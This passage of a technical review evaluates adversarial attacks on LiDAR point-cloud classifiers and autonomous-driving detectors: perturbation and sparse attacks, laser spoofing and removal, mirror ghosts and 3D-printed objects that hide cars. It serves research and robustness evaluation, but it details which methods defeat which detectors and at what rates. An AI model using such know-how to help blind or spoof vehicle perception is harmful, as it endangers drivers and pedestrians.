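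| PointNet++, one scale | 0.18 | 12.0 (7.6) | 27.2 (9.6) | 99.2 (100) | 22.8 (6.0) |
| PointNet++, one scale | 0.45 | 14.0 (7.2) | 30.8 (10.4) | 99.2 (100) | 27.6 (7.2) |
| DGCNN | 0.18 | 19.6 (9.2) | 46.0 (11.2) | 64.4 (31.2) | 94.8 (100) |
| DGCNN | 0.45 | 32.8 (9.6) | 48.8 (12.8) | 64.4 (30.4) | 97.2 (100) |

Hamdi and colleagues summarise the gain in transfer as "up to 40%". At these two budgets, the largest gain over Xiang and colleagues' attack is 36 percentage points, from DGCNN to the multi-scale PointNet++, and many gains are between 5 and 20. The rates also include objects that the networks misclassify without an attack, which make up 6.3% to 8.5% of unaltered shapes. Averaged over all pairs of different networks and all budgets, the transfer rate was 24.9% for AdvPC, 11.5% for Xiang and colleagues' attack and 8.9% for the nearest-neighbour attack, which is barely above the error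 rate on unaltered shapes.

Raising ε from 0.18 to 0.45 made little difference to transfer in most cases, probably because the search continues for a smaller change after it succeeds. When the limit was on L2 size instead, raising it from 1.8 to 4.0 increased DGCNN-to-PointNet transfer from 20.8% to 38.8% but reduced PointNet-to-DGCNN transfer from 22.0% to 15.6%.

These budgets are large. When a car 3.9 metres long is scaled to the same unit ball, one unit is about 2.2 metres, so 0.18 allows each point to move about 40 centimetres along every axis and 0.45 allows about a metre. Much of the transfer may come from this freedom. A separate comparison ran the hard-budget attack with and without the auto-encoder, at γ = 0.5 and an ε of 0.1 or 0.18. The auto-encoder helped on three of the four networks, but by less than the headline results suggest. Average transfer rose from 26.2% to 35.6% for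 attacks made on DGCNN, from 18.5% to 25.8% for the multi-scale PointNet++ and from 9.2% to 13.1% for PointNet. For the single-scale PointNet++ it stayed just under 8%.

Hamdi and colleagues also ran AdvPC against five defences. Each cell gives the percentage misclassified at ε = 0.18 and then at 0.45.

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++, several scales | PointNet++, one scale | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
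| None | 98.8 / 98.8 | 97.2 / 98.0 | 99.2 / 99.2 | 94.8 / 97.2 |
| Random removal of 10% of points | 97.6 / 97.2 | 80.4 / 78.8 | 90.4 / 89.6 | 80.0 / 85.6 |
| Outlier removal | 29.2 / 28.4 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 51.2 / 51.2 | 36.8 / 32.0 |
| Outlier removal, then added points (DUP-Net) | 12.4 / 11.2 | 43.2 / 42.0 | 33.6 / 38.8 | 43.6 / 37.2 |
| Training on attacked clouds | 41.6 / 44.8 | 36.4 / 32.8 | 76.4 / 76.4 | 39.6 / 42.4 |
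| A newly trained auto-encoder | 11.6 / 12.4 | 20.0 / 18.4 | 17.6 / 19.6 | 17.2 / 21.2 |

The paper's other headline claim, an improvement of "up to 38%" against defences, matches its result for random point removal on DGCNN at the larger budget, where AdvPC scored 85.6% and Xiang and colleagues' attack scored 47.6%. The gap is wider for the single-scale PointNet++ after training on attacked clouds, where AdvPC scored 76.4% and the other attack about 12%. But those clouds came from Xiang and colleagues' attack, so the network had been trained to resist that attack and not AdvPC.

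A second auto-encoder, trained on similar shapes, brought the error down to between 11.6% and 21.2%. This is evidence against the explanation for transfer, because the second auto-encoder should preserve most of the change if AdvPC really moved objects towards another class. AdvPC seems partly to exploit the particular auto-encoder it was optimised against.

AdvPC's advantage also shrinks for targeted attacks. Against an undefended DGCNN at ε = 0.18, AdvPC scored 66.4% and Xiang and colleagues' attack scored 77.1%. With outlier removal, the scores fell to 21.9% and 24.1%. Hamdi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict within AdvPC, which aims for a specific wrong class for the altered cloud but accepts any wrong class for the rebuilt one.

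### Moving only a few points

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) examines how few points an attacker needs to change. In one example, changing 15 of 1,024 points is enough to fool PointNet. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, address the same problem with an attack called sparse cooperative perturbation (SCP). They point out that earlier methods choose points one by one, although a network combines neighbouring points and the effect of moving one can depend on the others.

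SCP starts with the 256 points whose movement affects the loss most. It then builds a group one point at a time, using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the effect of moving one point changes as another moves. A point joins if the loss still curves upwards in every direction the group could move, which makes it locally convex, or if it very nearly does. Finally, SCP optimises the shifts of the chosen points as Xiang and colleagues do.

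The theory behind this choice has a gap. Tang and colleagues call points cooperative if moving them together gives a higher loss than the weighted average of moving each alone, and claim that convexity guarantees this. But convexity implies the opposite inequality. It may still be useful, because the attacker in their formula minimises the loss, but the support for SCP comes from the experiments.

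SCP fooled all four classifiers in every attempt, moving an average of 34 points for PointNet, 62 for DGCNN, 52 for a transformer and 49 for the recent Mamba3D. In the same comparison, the 2020 method succeeded against PointNet 89.4% of the time with 36 points, but against the transformer only 54.7% of the time with 207. GeoA3 and SI-Adv also reached 100%, but moved nearly every point. Tang and colleagues describe their reduction as two orders of magnitude, but by their own counts it is closer to a factor of 20.

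An attack that moves fewer points has to move each one further. When Tang and colleagues limited SCP to two points, it still fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time, with an L2 size of 0.45. If both points move equally far, each moves about 0.32, like the obvious outlier in the worked example. With 34 points, the L2 size is 0.52, or about 0.09 per point. A sparse attack can therefore be easy to see, and an outlier filter may most easily catch the attacks that move the fewest points.

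Tang and colleagues also forced the chosen points to lie close together, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch and stuck it on a printed object. PointNet misclassified the rescanned objects shown in the paper. They leave black-box attacks and transfer between models to future work. The group's other attacks from 2025 aim at transfer by deforming a shape through a surrounding cage or through its medial axis, a kind of internal skeleton.

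### From complete shapes to road scans

Xiang and colleagues' test, which AdvPC reuses, has ten classes, none of them road users: aeroplane, bed, bookshelf, bottle, chair, monitor, sofa, table, toilet and vase. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) attack point clouds of traffic objects in *Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation*. Their method splits the perturbation into two parts and jointly optimises the parts and the whole, carrying over momentum from earlier steps, to move the result far from the decision boundary. They report the highest success and transfer scores in their comparison, on both real and synthetic data.

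Changing the objects doesn't remove the other differences between computer-made shapes and real scans. A computer-made shape has evenly spaced points on every side, whereas a scan of a parked car covers only its near sides, with few points if the car is far away. An attack that relies on moving points on the far side would have none to move. But 34 points are 3% of a ModelNet40 cloud and could be most of a distant car, so success rates on full shapes could overstate or understate the danger. SCP also succeeded every time on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scans of real objects, which suggests that imperfect data alone doesn't protect against attack. However, Tang and colleagues resampled those scans to 1,024 points each, so the result is little evidence about very sparse scans.

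A moving vehicle also rescans the car every tenth of a second, and the pulses land in slightly different places each time, whereas the attacks on CAD shapes alter one fixed sample of points. Deleting a random 10% of the points reduced the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack on DGCNN from 100% to 43% at the smaller budget, and a new scan replaces every point.

A classifier has to give every point cloud one of its labels, so these attacks can only change the label. A detector can also miss the object, which may be its most dangerous error.

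## Attacking detectors on whole road scans

Besides missing an object, a detector can draw a box on empty road, or put a box in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, adapted the attacks on single shapes to cover all of these errors. Instead of a margin between two classes, they use the detection loss, the same error that training reduces. It adds up mistakes in class, position, size and heading over every labelled object in the scan. The attack minimises

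−L(x′, G) + λ · D(x, x′)

where L is the detection loss, G is the list of true boxes, and D is again the size of the change. The minus sign means that the search pushes the loss up. It doesn't aim at a particular car, and any increase in the total error counts.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) builds the same attacks into a simulator based on CARLA. The paper describes the attacks as changes to the detector's digital input, not the physical scene. To carry one out exactly, an attacker would need access to the data passing from the sensor to the detector.

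### What a full scan changes

Most points in a road scan lie on the road, walls and vegetation, and few lie on any one road user. A limit that allows an attack to change only a small percentage of the scan can therefore be large relative to a single road user. For example, an attack allowed to delete 2% of a 100,000-point scan can delete 2,000 points, while a car 50 metres away may have only a few dozen.

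The grid also makes gradient attacks harder. SECOND, a faster successor to VoxelNet, represents each voxel by the average of its points. The loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to every point in a voxel, so a gradient attack pushes them all in the same direction and can't change their arrangement. The gradient is also valid only while each point stays in its voxel. SECOND's voxels are 5 centimetres wide, so a shift of 10 centimetres can carry a point across one or two boundaries, and the gradient doesn't account for the effect of crossing them.

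Zhang, Hou and Yuan measured the effect on KITTI, moving each point by up to 10 centimetres. When they kept every point in its original voxel, SECOND retained 98.6% of its mean average precision. When they sorted the moved points into voxels again, as a working detector would, it retained 93.8%. With a limit of 7 centimetres, it did slightly better than on clean scans. When they moved the points in the opposite direction to the one given by the gradient, SECOND retained only 70.8%, so the original attack had not found the worst case. With voxels 20 centimetres wide, fewer points cross a boundary, and following the gradient worked better than reversing it.

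The formula also doesn't account for each pulse normally returning from only the nearest surface on its path, although some sensors also report a second, weaker return. Moving a point along its own ray imitates an error in measured distance, but moving it sideways puts it on a different ray, which may already have a return from something nearer. The Waymo sensor's rays are about 0.136 degrees apart horizontally, or about 5 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, so a sideways shift of 10 centimetres crosses two of them. Deleting points is similarly unrealistic, because a pulse that no longer hits a car should normally carry on to whatever is behind it.

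Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that their altered scans are plausible even without an attacker, because rain, vibration and the lasers of other vehicles also shift, remove and add points. Natural errors of that size do occur, but they don't move each point in a direction that increases one network's loss, so the results are weak evidence of how the detectors would cope with ordinary noise.

### Moving, deleting and adding points

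The three attacks work much as they do on single shapes. The perturbation attack takes 40 small steps. The detachment attack ranks the points by the size of the loss gradient at each and deletes 2% of the scan in ten rounds. The attachment attack adds 164 points on KITTI, initially placing them at the most influential existing points.

The table shows the percentage of its mean average precision that each of eight detectors lost on KITTI. The limits were 10 centimetres for moved points and 30 centimetres for added ones.

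| Detector | Input to the network | Moving | Deleting | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 29.2 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 19.8 | 35.2 | 8.6 |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 24.9 | 35.5 | 7.4 |
| PDV | Voxels | 38.4 | 51.9 | 35.9 |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 92.7 | 34.9 | 10.2 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 50.2 | 36.8 | 9.4 |
| 3DSSD | Points | 80.9 | 42.3 | 31.7 |
| PointRCNN | Points | 85.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |

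Two of the weak spots probably come from the detectors' design. PDV uses the number of points inside a candidate box to adjust its confidence, which would explain why adding and deleting points hurt it more than the other voxel detectors. PointPillars seems vulnerable to moved points because it appends to each point's coordinates the point's offsets from the pillar's centre and from the average position of the pillar's points. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained a version without these offsets, its loss under moved points fell from 92.7% to 35.8%. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference.

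The voxel detectors are less resistant to moved points than they look, because attacks made on other networks did more damage. Scans altered to fool PointRCNN reduced SECOND's precision by 50.2%, compared with 29.2% for the attack that used SECOND's own gradients. Scans altered to fool a segmentation network, which labels points instead of drawing boxes, reduced it by 51.9%. A white-box attacker could have made the same changes, so SECOND's worst-case loss within this budget is at least 51.9%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan therefore decline to call voxel detectors inherently robust.

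### A 2026 benchmark with the opposite ranking

Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo in July 2026. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D work on voxels. FocalFormer3D is a transformer designed to recover objects that a first pass misses. PointPillars and PillarNeSt work on pillars. PillarNeSt is newer and processes the pillars with a large pre-trained network.

Besides moving, adding and deleting points, they ran a feature-level attack, which also shifts coordinates but aims to disturb the network's internal features. The fifth attack was LiDAttack, a black-box method that Chen, Liao and colleagues published in 2025. Chandorkar and colleagues describe its output as a universal noise pattern.

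The table shows the percentage of average precision lost on nuScenes. The number before the slash is for cars, and the number after it is for pedestrians and cyclists together. A negative number means average precision rose.

| Attack | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D | PillarNeSt | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 65.5 / 85.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 10.0 / 23.9 |
| Adding points | 3.9 / 21.9 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 85.4 / 36.5 |
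| Deleting points | 15.1 / 31.7 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 25.9 / 17.7 |
| Feature-level | 16.6 / 41.9 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| LiDAttack | −0.1 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

CenterPoint gets much worse at detecting cars when points are moved but hardly changes when points are added, and the opposite is true of PointPillars. With moved points, the gap between the two is even wider on Waymo, where CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its precision on cars, FocalFormer3D 88.5%, PillarNeSt 18.6% and PointPillars 9.4%.

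Chandorkar and colleagues explain this by the coarseness of pillars. A pillar merges all the points above one patch of ground, so small shifts largely disappear, whereas the voxel detectors depend on fine local detail. Added points affect a pillar more than small shifts do, which fits PointPillars' use of max-pooling, where one extreme point can dominate.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan found almost exactly the reverse for the same detector. PointPillars lost 92.7% when the attack moved points and 10.2% when it added them. They too pointed to the pillar encoding, but said it made the detector fragile.

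The two studies used different datasets and implementations, and the experiment with reversed gradients shows how much an implementation can affect the results. Each explanation might be right for the attack in its own study, but neither supports a general claim that pillars make a detector robust or vulnerable to moved points. To settle the question, researchers would need to run both versions of each attack on the same trained network with the same budget.

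The studies also disagree about whether denser scans make detectors more robust. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found detectors more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, which they attribute to Waymo's higher resolution. PDV, for example, lost 15.6% on Waymo and 38.4% on KITTI when points were moved. Chandorkar and colleagues found that CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D did much worse on Waymo than on the sparser nuScenes, and concluded that density and robustness are largely unrelated. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the sensor, the streets and the amount of training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of density.

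### Pedestrians, headings and distance

On nuScenes, detection of pedestrians and cyclists degraded more than detection of cars in nearly every combination of detector and attack. The exceptions were PointPillars under added and deleted points. On Waymo, car detection sometimes degraded more. Under the feature-level attack, one of the voxel detectors lost 82.1% of its precision on cars and 56.7% on pedestrians and cyclists. Chandorkar and colleagues point out that a person fills only a few pillars and has a distinctive vertical outline, so a small change affects much of the information available to the detector. Across the study, the attacks caused more missed objects than false boxes.

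Among the objects the detectors found on nuScenes, the attacks disturbed the boxes' heading more than their size or position. When points were deleted, FocalFormer3D made fewer outright errors, but some of its boxes pointed well away from the true direction. A planner uses heading to predict where a car will go next, so a parked car that seems to be turning into the lane could cause unnecessary braking. Average precision doesn't directly penalise heading errors.

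Chandorkar and colleagues also grouped objects by distance (under 20 metres, 20 to 35 metres, and 35 to 50 metres). Nearby objects have more points and were less vulnerable in most cases, but they were about as vulnerable as distant objects to the two attacks that shift coordinates. Misses at short range matter because they leave a vehicle the least time to recover.

Chandorkar and colleagues also found that deleting an object's inner points did more harm than deleting its outer ones. To separate the two groups, they shrank each object's box to 80% of its size, which left roughly half of the points inside.

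### Does a black-box attacker fail?

LiDAttack barely affected any of the four detectors, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to black-box attack. That conclusion is too broad for a test of one method, because the attack may instead transfer poorly to these models and settings.

Transfer attacks, which are also black-box attacks, did far better in Zhang, Hou and Yuan's study. When scans were altered to fool a different detector, with a limit of 10 centimetres, seven of the eight models lost between 40% and 50% of their precision in the worst case, and PointPillars lost 19.5%. Deleting the points that mattered most to PDV reduced the precision of every other detector, including PointPillars, by between 47% and 56%. The attacker in these tests could edit the scan freely but needed no access to the target network.

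### What an outside light source can do

A person with a laser at the roadside has far less control. To reproduce the perturbation attack, they would have to shift 100,000 returns individually, each by a few centimetres. Published spoofing attacks are coarser. They add a group of points, or remove or scramble the returns from part of the view. The damage that moved points do to CenterPoint is therefore weak evidence of what this attacker could do.

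Zhang and colleagues review earlier attacks in their work on the ATLAS benchmark. They cite an attack on the sensor that Cao and colleagues published in 2019, and a 2020 study in which Sun and colleagues showed that 140 injected points, suitably arranged, were enough to make an attack feasible. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) attributes the weakness Sun and colleagues identified to detectors ignoring occlusion patterns. A real car may return very few points because it is far away or a van hides most of it. Detectors learn to accept such sparse cars without checking whether a van is actually there.

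By 2023, a system called PLA-LiDAR could inject thousands of points by replaying recorded objects, and it caused false detections in 51% to 98% of cases on PointPillars and SECOND. The 16,000 points reported for PhantomLidar in 2025 came from electromagnetic interference, so they don't measure how many points light alone can inject.

Other researchers removed real returns. In 2023, Sato and colleagues hid vehicles by exploiting the sensor's noise filter, and Cao and colleagues also removed returns. A later method, high-frequency removal, floods the receiver with pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as completely randomised, because false returns overwhelm the real echo of nearly every pulse the sensor sends out.

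### Newer sensors

To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the sensor will fire, because an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. Many newer sensors therefore vary their timing at random. In Guesmi and Shafique's comparison, five of the six newer models do so, and none of the three first-generation Velodyne models does. Another protection is fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and rejects returns that lack it.

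Random timing makes it hard to fake a convincing car, but flooding doesn't depend on timing in the same way. *Neural Reconstruction* cites tests in which existing sensor protections could not prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. Once the sensor converts the received light into points, the false returns look statistically like real ones. The paper therefore proposes working from the full waveform, the record of the light arriving over time, where traces of the true echo may remain.

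A mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses, so it avoids protections against light from other sources. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to create ghost points in scans from the AT-128, a recent automotive LiDAR with built-in interference protection. The attack targeted localization, the software that works out the vehicle's position, and the error reached 6.03 metres across three localization methods. This shows that such protection can be bypassed, but not that a mirror could make a detector miss a car.

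*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) also attacks localization. Earlier spoofing often failed in city streets and indoors, where many real features help to fix the vehicle's position. Nagata and colleagues changed the injected shapes over time and succeeded more often in such places. They report that comparing the localization result with data from the vehicle's inertial sensors detects the attack.

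### Moving vehicles

Distance and motion make spoofing harder. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that spoofing requires precise aim, close synchronisation and continuous interaction with the sensor, which are hard to sustain against a moving platform. It instead proposes malware inside the LiDAR, which avoids this problem but assumes that someone has already tampered with the device.

Sato and colleagues tested outside attacks at high speed and long distance in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking. Adaptive high-frequency removal, which fires only while the sensor scans the target, could remove every point from a distant vehicle with a sector 20 degrees wide. It did not fire on every scan, because the equipment must first detect the sensor's pulse, and how often it did so depended on the distance. Motion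 therefore still makes the attack harder but no longer rules it out.

A vehicle moves while its LiDAR completes a sweep, so software uses the recorded trajectory to correct the points' positions. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that falsifies this trajectory, which distorts the whole sweep without altering the laser returns.

### What spoofing does to modern detectors

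Most published spoofing tests used early detectors that read one scan at a time. ATLAS simulates the measured spoofing capabilities against a more varied set of nine detectors. For injection, it copies the returns of real cars and replays them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle. For removal, it uses the firing and removal rates that Sato and colleagues measured. Each attack lasts up to 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds.

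The table shows two of the twelve settings: stationary phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points, and removal across a 60-degree sector. LoGoNet also uses camera images.

| Detector | Scans combined | Clean mAP | Phantoms detected (%) | Cars hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32 | 77 |
| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 37 | 68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33 | 74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34 | 73 |
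| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37 | 71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45 | 59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46 | 53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors resist removal better but detect more phantoms. In their figures, both effects seem to depend more on the number of scans combined. DSVT, which uses one scan, is almost as accurate as the best multi-scan models, yet its results resemble those of the other single-scan detectors. CenterPoint-4f, which combines four, is less accurate than DSVT but has results closer to those of the multi-scan group. Going from one scan to four raised CenterPoint's phantom rate from 32% to 45% and cut the share of cars hidden from 77% to 59%.

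Camera images gave LoGoNet little protection against phantoms, even though ATLAS alters only the laser data and the camera would have shown an empty road. A stricter confidence threshold would not remove all the phantoms either, because for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the detected phantoms had confidence scores above 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training technique makes detectors more likely to report phantom cars. Developers often copy cars from one scan and paste them into another to give the detector more examples, and the pasted cars can break the rules of occlusion. A detector trained this way may learn to accept a car in an impossible place, much as Sun and colleagues' work suggested. The evidence is indirect. Adding a memory of earlier occupancy to PHiM helped against removal but slightly increased the phantom rate, which Zhang and colleagues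 take as a sign that training is the cause. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted cars.

Whether the attack hides a car depends heavily on removing the last few points. With a 20-degree sector, the simulated attack deletes every point in the sector when it fires, and every detector missed the car at least 94% of the time. With a 60-degree sector, it leaves one point in ten, and the detectors missed the car only 50% to 77% of the time. These misses include cars that were detected but whose boxes were too far out of place.

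Earlier scans protect a detector less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues removed points across 40 degrees, the first affected scan hid about 47% of cars from CenterPoint-4f, and after four affected scans about 90% were hidden. The figure fell to about 15% as soon as one clean scan arrived, even though the three scans before it were still corrupted. If an attacker lost aim for a tenth of a second, the detector would therefore find most of the hidden cars again.

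## Building objects that a LiDAR detector misreads

A spoofing attack stops working when its laser is no longer aimed at the sensor. But a solid object reflects the sensor's own pulses in every scan while it is in view, so the attacker needs only a shape that makes the detector fail.

The search for that shape runs in software and starts from a mesh, such as a cube or a sphere. The software casts simulated laser rays at the mesh, merges the resulting points into a recorded road scan and runs the detector. It then moves the corners of the mesh slightly to make the detector do worse, within limits on size and roughness, and repeats this over many scans and positions. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this procedure against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call their method LiDAR-Adv and believe it was the first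 to attack a LiDAR-based driving system with adversarial objects.

### Casting rays at a mesh

In ray casting, each laser pulse is a straight line from the sensor in a fixed direction r. The software finds the triangles of the mesh that the line crosses and keeps the nearest crossing, because a real pulse reflects off the first surface it meets. If the vector n is perpendicular to a triangle and v is the position of one of its corners relative to the sensor, the ray reaches the triangle's plane at a distance

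t = (n · v) / (n · r)

The simulated return is the point t·r, if that point lies inside the triangle. Moving a corner of the triangle changes t smoothly, so the search can use gradients to calculate how a small change to the mesh would move each point. Each point can move only along its own ray, which rules out the impossible sideways shifts that some attacks on recorded scans make. But a ray either hits the object or misses it, so the gradient doesn't account for the extra pulse that a slightly wider object would reflect.

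LiDAR-Adv takes its ray directions from a real scan by drawing a line from the sensor to every recorded point. This preserves the irregularities of a real sensor but omits pulses that never returned, so an object against the sky would get too few points. LiDAR-Adv also deletes the recorded points behind the object. Tu and colleagues (2020), who place their object on a car roof, instead generate rays from the sensor's specifications and add the new points to the scan without deleting any old ones.

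The object returns few points. The Velodyne HDL-64E, which recorded the KITTI data, spaces its laser lines about 0.4 degrees apart. At 20 metres the lines are 20 × tan 0.4°, or about 0.14 metres, apart, so three or four lines hit an object half a metre tall. At 40 metres, one or two do. LiDAR-Adv's simulated sensor has about 2,000 horizontal directions, so the points on each line are about 6 centimetres apart at 20 metres. With these spacings, a half-metre cube would return roughly 30 points at 20 metres and about seven at 40.

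As the vehicle moves, a bump a few centimetres high can fall between two laser lines in one scan and be hit by one in the next. A shape optimised for a single scan may work only because of where the lines happened to fall, so the search has to cover many positions. A detector may also miss a small, distant object of any shape. Apollo, for example, discards any cluster of three points or fewer. To show that the shape causes the failure, a tester has to check that the detector finds a plain object of the same size in the same place.

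### Scoring the detector and moving the corners

To hide a car, Tu and colleagues minimise

L = −Σ IoU(y, y*) · log(1 − s) + λ · roughness

where y* is the car's true box, y is a box that the detector proposes and s is the confidence of that proposal. The sum covers every proposal with both a confidence and an IoU above 0.1.

A proposal with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 adds 0.8 × 2.30, or 1.84, to the loss. Cutting its confidence to 0.5 reduces that to 0.55. A proposal with a confidence of 0.9 but an IoU of 0.2 adds 0.46. The loss falls fastest when the search suppresses confident boxes that fit the car well, but it also includes poorer fits that could otherwise replace them. The IoU is only a weight, and the search lowers the boxes' confidence without trying to move them, because Tu and colleagues regard missed detections as the most serious errors.

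The mesh starts as a sphere with 162 corners and 320 triangles. To keep the mesh within the size limit, a function that levels off at the edge of the allowed box sets each corner's position, so no step can move a corner outside the box. The whole object may shift by up to 10 centimetres horizontally but not vertically, because a vertical shift would sink it into the roof or leave it hovering above.

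Some detectors block the gradient before it reaches the mesh. Apollo sorts points into grid cells and calculates features of each cell, such as the number of points and their maximum height. A small shift usually leaves a point in the same cell, so the count doesn't change and its gradient is zero. LiDAR-Adv replaces the count with an approximation that divides each point among the eight nearest cells.

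*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with cells one unit wide. A point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) lies in the cell centred on (1, 1, 0). Simple interpolation gives that cell a share of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, but the true share is 1. A steeper function brings the share close to 1 but leaves almost no gradient over most of the cell. LiDAR-Adv therefore also offers a blend of a steep function and a gradual one.

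For detectors that block gradients, Tu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which searches without them. In each round, it keeps the best of 16 candidate meshes and replaces the rest with new ones, each made by mixing the parameters of two old candidates. It is more likely to pick better candidates as parents, and it also changes some of the new meshes at random. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm did almost as well as the gradient search.

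### An object on the road

Cao and colleagues first tried to hide objects 50 and 75 centimetres across from Apollo in simulation, each in 45 combinations of position and angle. LiDAR-Adv hid the smaller object in 32 combinations and the larger in 23. An evolutionary search that used only the detector's outputs hid the smaller object in 28 and the larger in 16. The larger object was probably harder to hide because it returned more points.

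They also made Apollo detect the object but give it a chosen wrong label, such as "pedestrian". They started from four simple shapes, tried four target labels for each, and succeeded in 75% of cases.

The physical test used one 3D-printed object, optimised over a range of positions and angles. A car carrying an HDL-64E LiDAR drove past it. Apollo did not detect the printed object in any of 36 frames, but it detected a plain box in 12 of 18.

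Apollo therefore missed even the plain box in a third of the frames, so not all 36 misses can be attributed to the shape. If the frames were independent, a miss rate of one third would almost never produce 36 misses in a row. But successive frames from one drive show the same object from nearly the same place, and the car passed the two objects at different speeds. The test is good evidence that a printed shape can go undetected when scanned by a real sensor, but it doesn't give a reliable success rate for other roads or objects.

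### Cargo on the roof

Tu and colleagues criticised LiDAR-Adv for optimising each object on only a few frames. They wanted one object that would hide any car in any scene, so they optimised it over 6,864 cars from KITTI and tested it on 6,544 others. They placed the object on the roof because other vehicles rarely block the view of that part of a car. To find the roof in a scan, they fitted a car shape from a learned model to the recorded points and took the top 20 centimetres of that shape.

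The object hid 77.3% of cars from PIXOR, a detector that works on a grid of occupied and empty cells, and 80.9% from a version whose cells record the density of points. It was less effective against PointPillars, at 57.5%, and PointRCNN, at 32.3%. Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN is more robust because it proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car produces too many proposals for the object to suppress. The success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero for cars near the sensor.

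Transfer depended heavily on the detector used in the search. The object made on PointPillars hid 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, but the object made on PIXOR hid only 8.2% from PointPillars. Between two copies of PIXOR trained from different random starting points, transfer was 53.9% in one direction and 73.5% in the other.

An attacker might prefer an object that looks like ordinary cargo. Tu and colleagues also started from models of everyday objects and moved each corner by at most 3 centimetres. The table shows the percentage of cars that each object hid from PIXOR.

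| Object on the roof | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 |
| Bike | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 |

A PointNet classifier still recognised nearly all the altered objects, so the changes did not disguise the couch as something else. But the search could also rotate each object freely and slide it by up to 10 centimetres, so some of the gain may come from the couch's angle rather than its new shape. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. If the angle matters most, the result is more worrying for ordinary driving, because someone could strap a couch to a roof at that angle by accident.

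### How much a plain sphere does

Tu and colleagues tested their starting sphere on the density version of PIXOR and found it had little effect. Cheng and colleagues repeated this control on five detectors and got different results. They also reran Tu and colleagues' method with its original settings and compared it with their own attacks. One of these attacks multiplies each proposal's IoU by its raw score, which the detector later converts into a confidence between 0 and 1.

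Cheng and colleagues report the relative fall in average precision. The table shows the average precision that remains, calculated from their figures for 3D boxes on KITTI.

| Detector | No object | Plain sphere | Tu and colleagues' method | Cheng and colleagues' raw-score attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.6 | 57.2 | 49.5 | 43.2 |
| PointRCNN | 78.7 | 66.6 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 66.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
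| Voxel-RCNN | 85.7 | 76.1 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| SECOND | 81.8 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 67.8 |

On PointPillars, the sphere cuts average precision by 26.3% and the optimised mesh cuts it by 44.3%, so putting any large ball on the roof accounts for more than half of the mesh's effect. Across the five detectors, the sphere accounts for 37% to 70% of the drop. Without the sphere as a control, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the optimised shape.

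Much of the sphere's effect probably comes from errors in the height of the predicted boxes. When Cheng and colleagues compared boxes in plan view, the sphere lowered PointPillars' score by only 7.1%. If a detector makes the box for a 1.5-metre-tall car 65 centimetres too tall by including part of the sphere, the 3D IoU falls just below the required 0.7, even though the box covers the right area of road. This may also explain why Tu and colleagues, who compared boxes only in plan view, saw so little effect.

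On PV-RCNN, the older method's search made the object less effective than the sphere it started from. PV-RCNN first proposes boxes and then refines them, and Cheng and colleagues note that earlier attacks usually target the first stage. A mesh that suppresses first-stage proposals might still leave enough for the second stage to refine, though they don't test this explanation.

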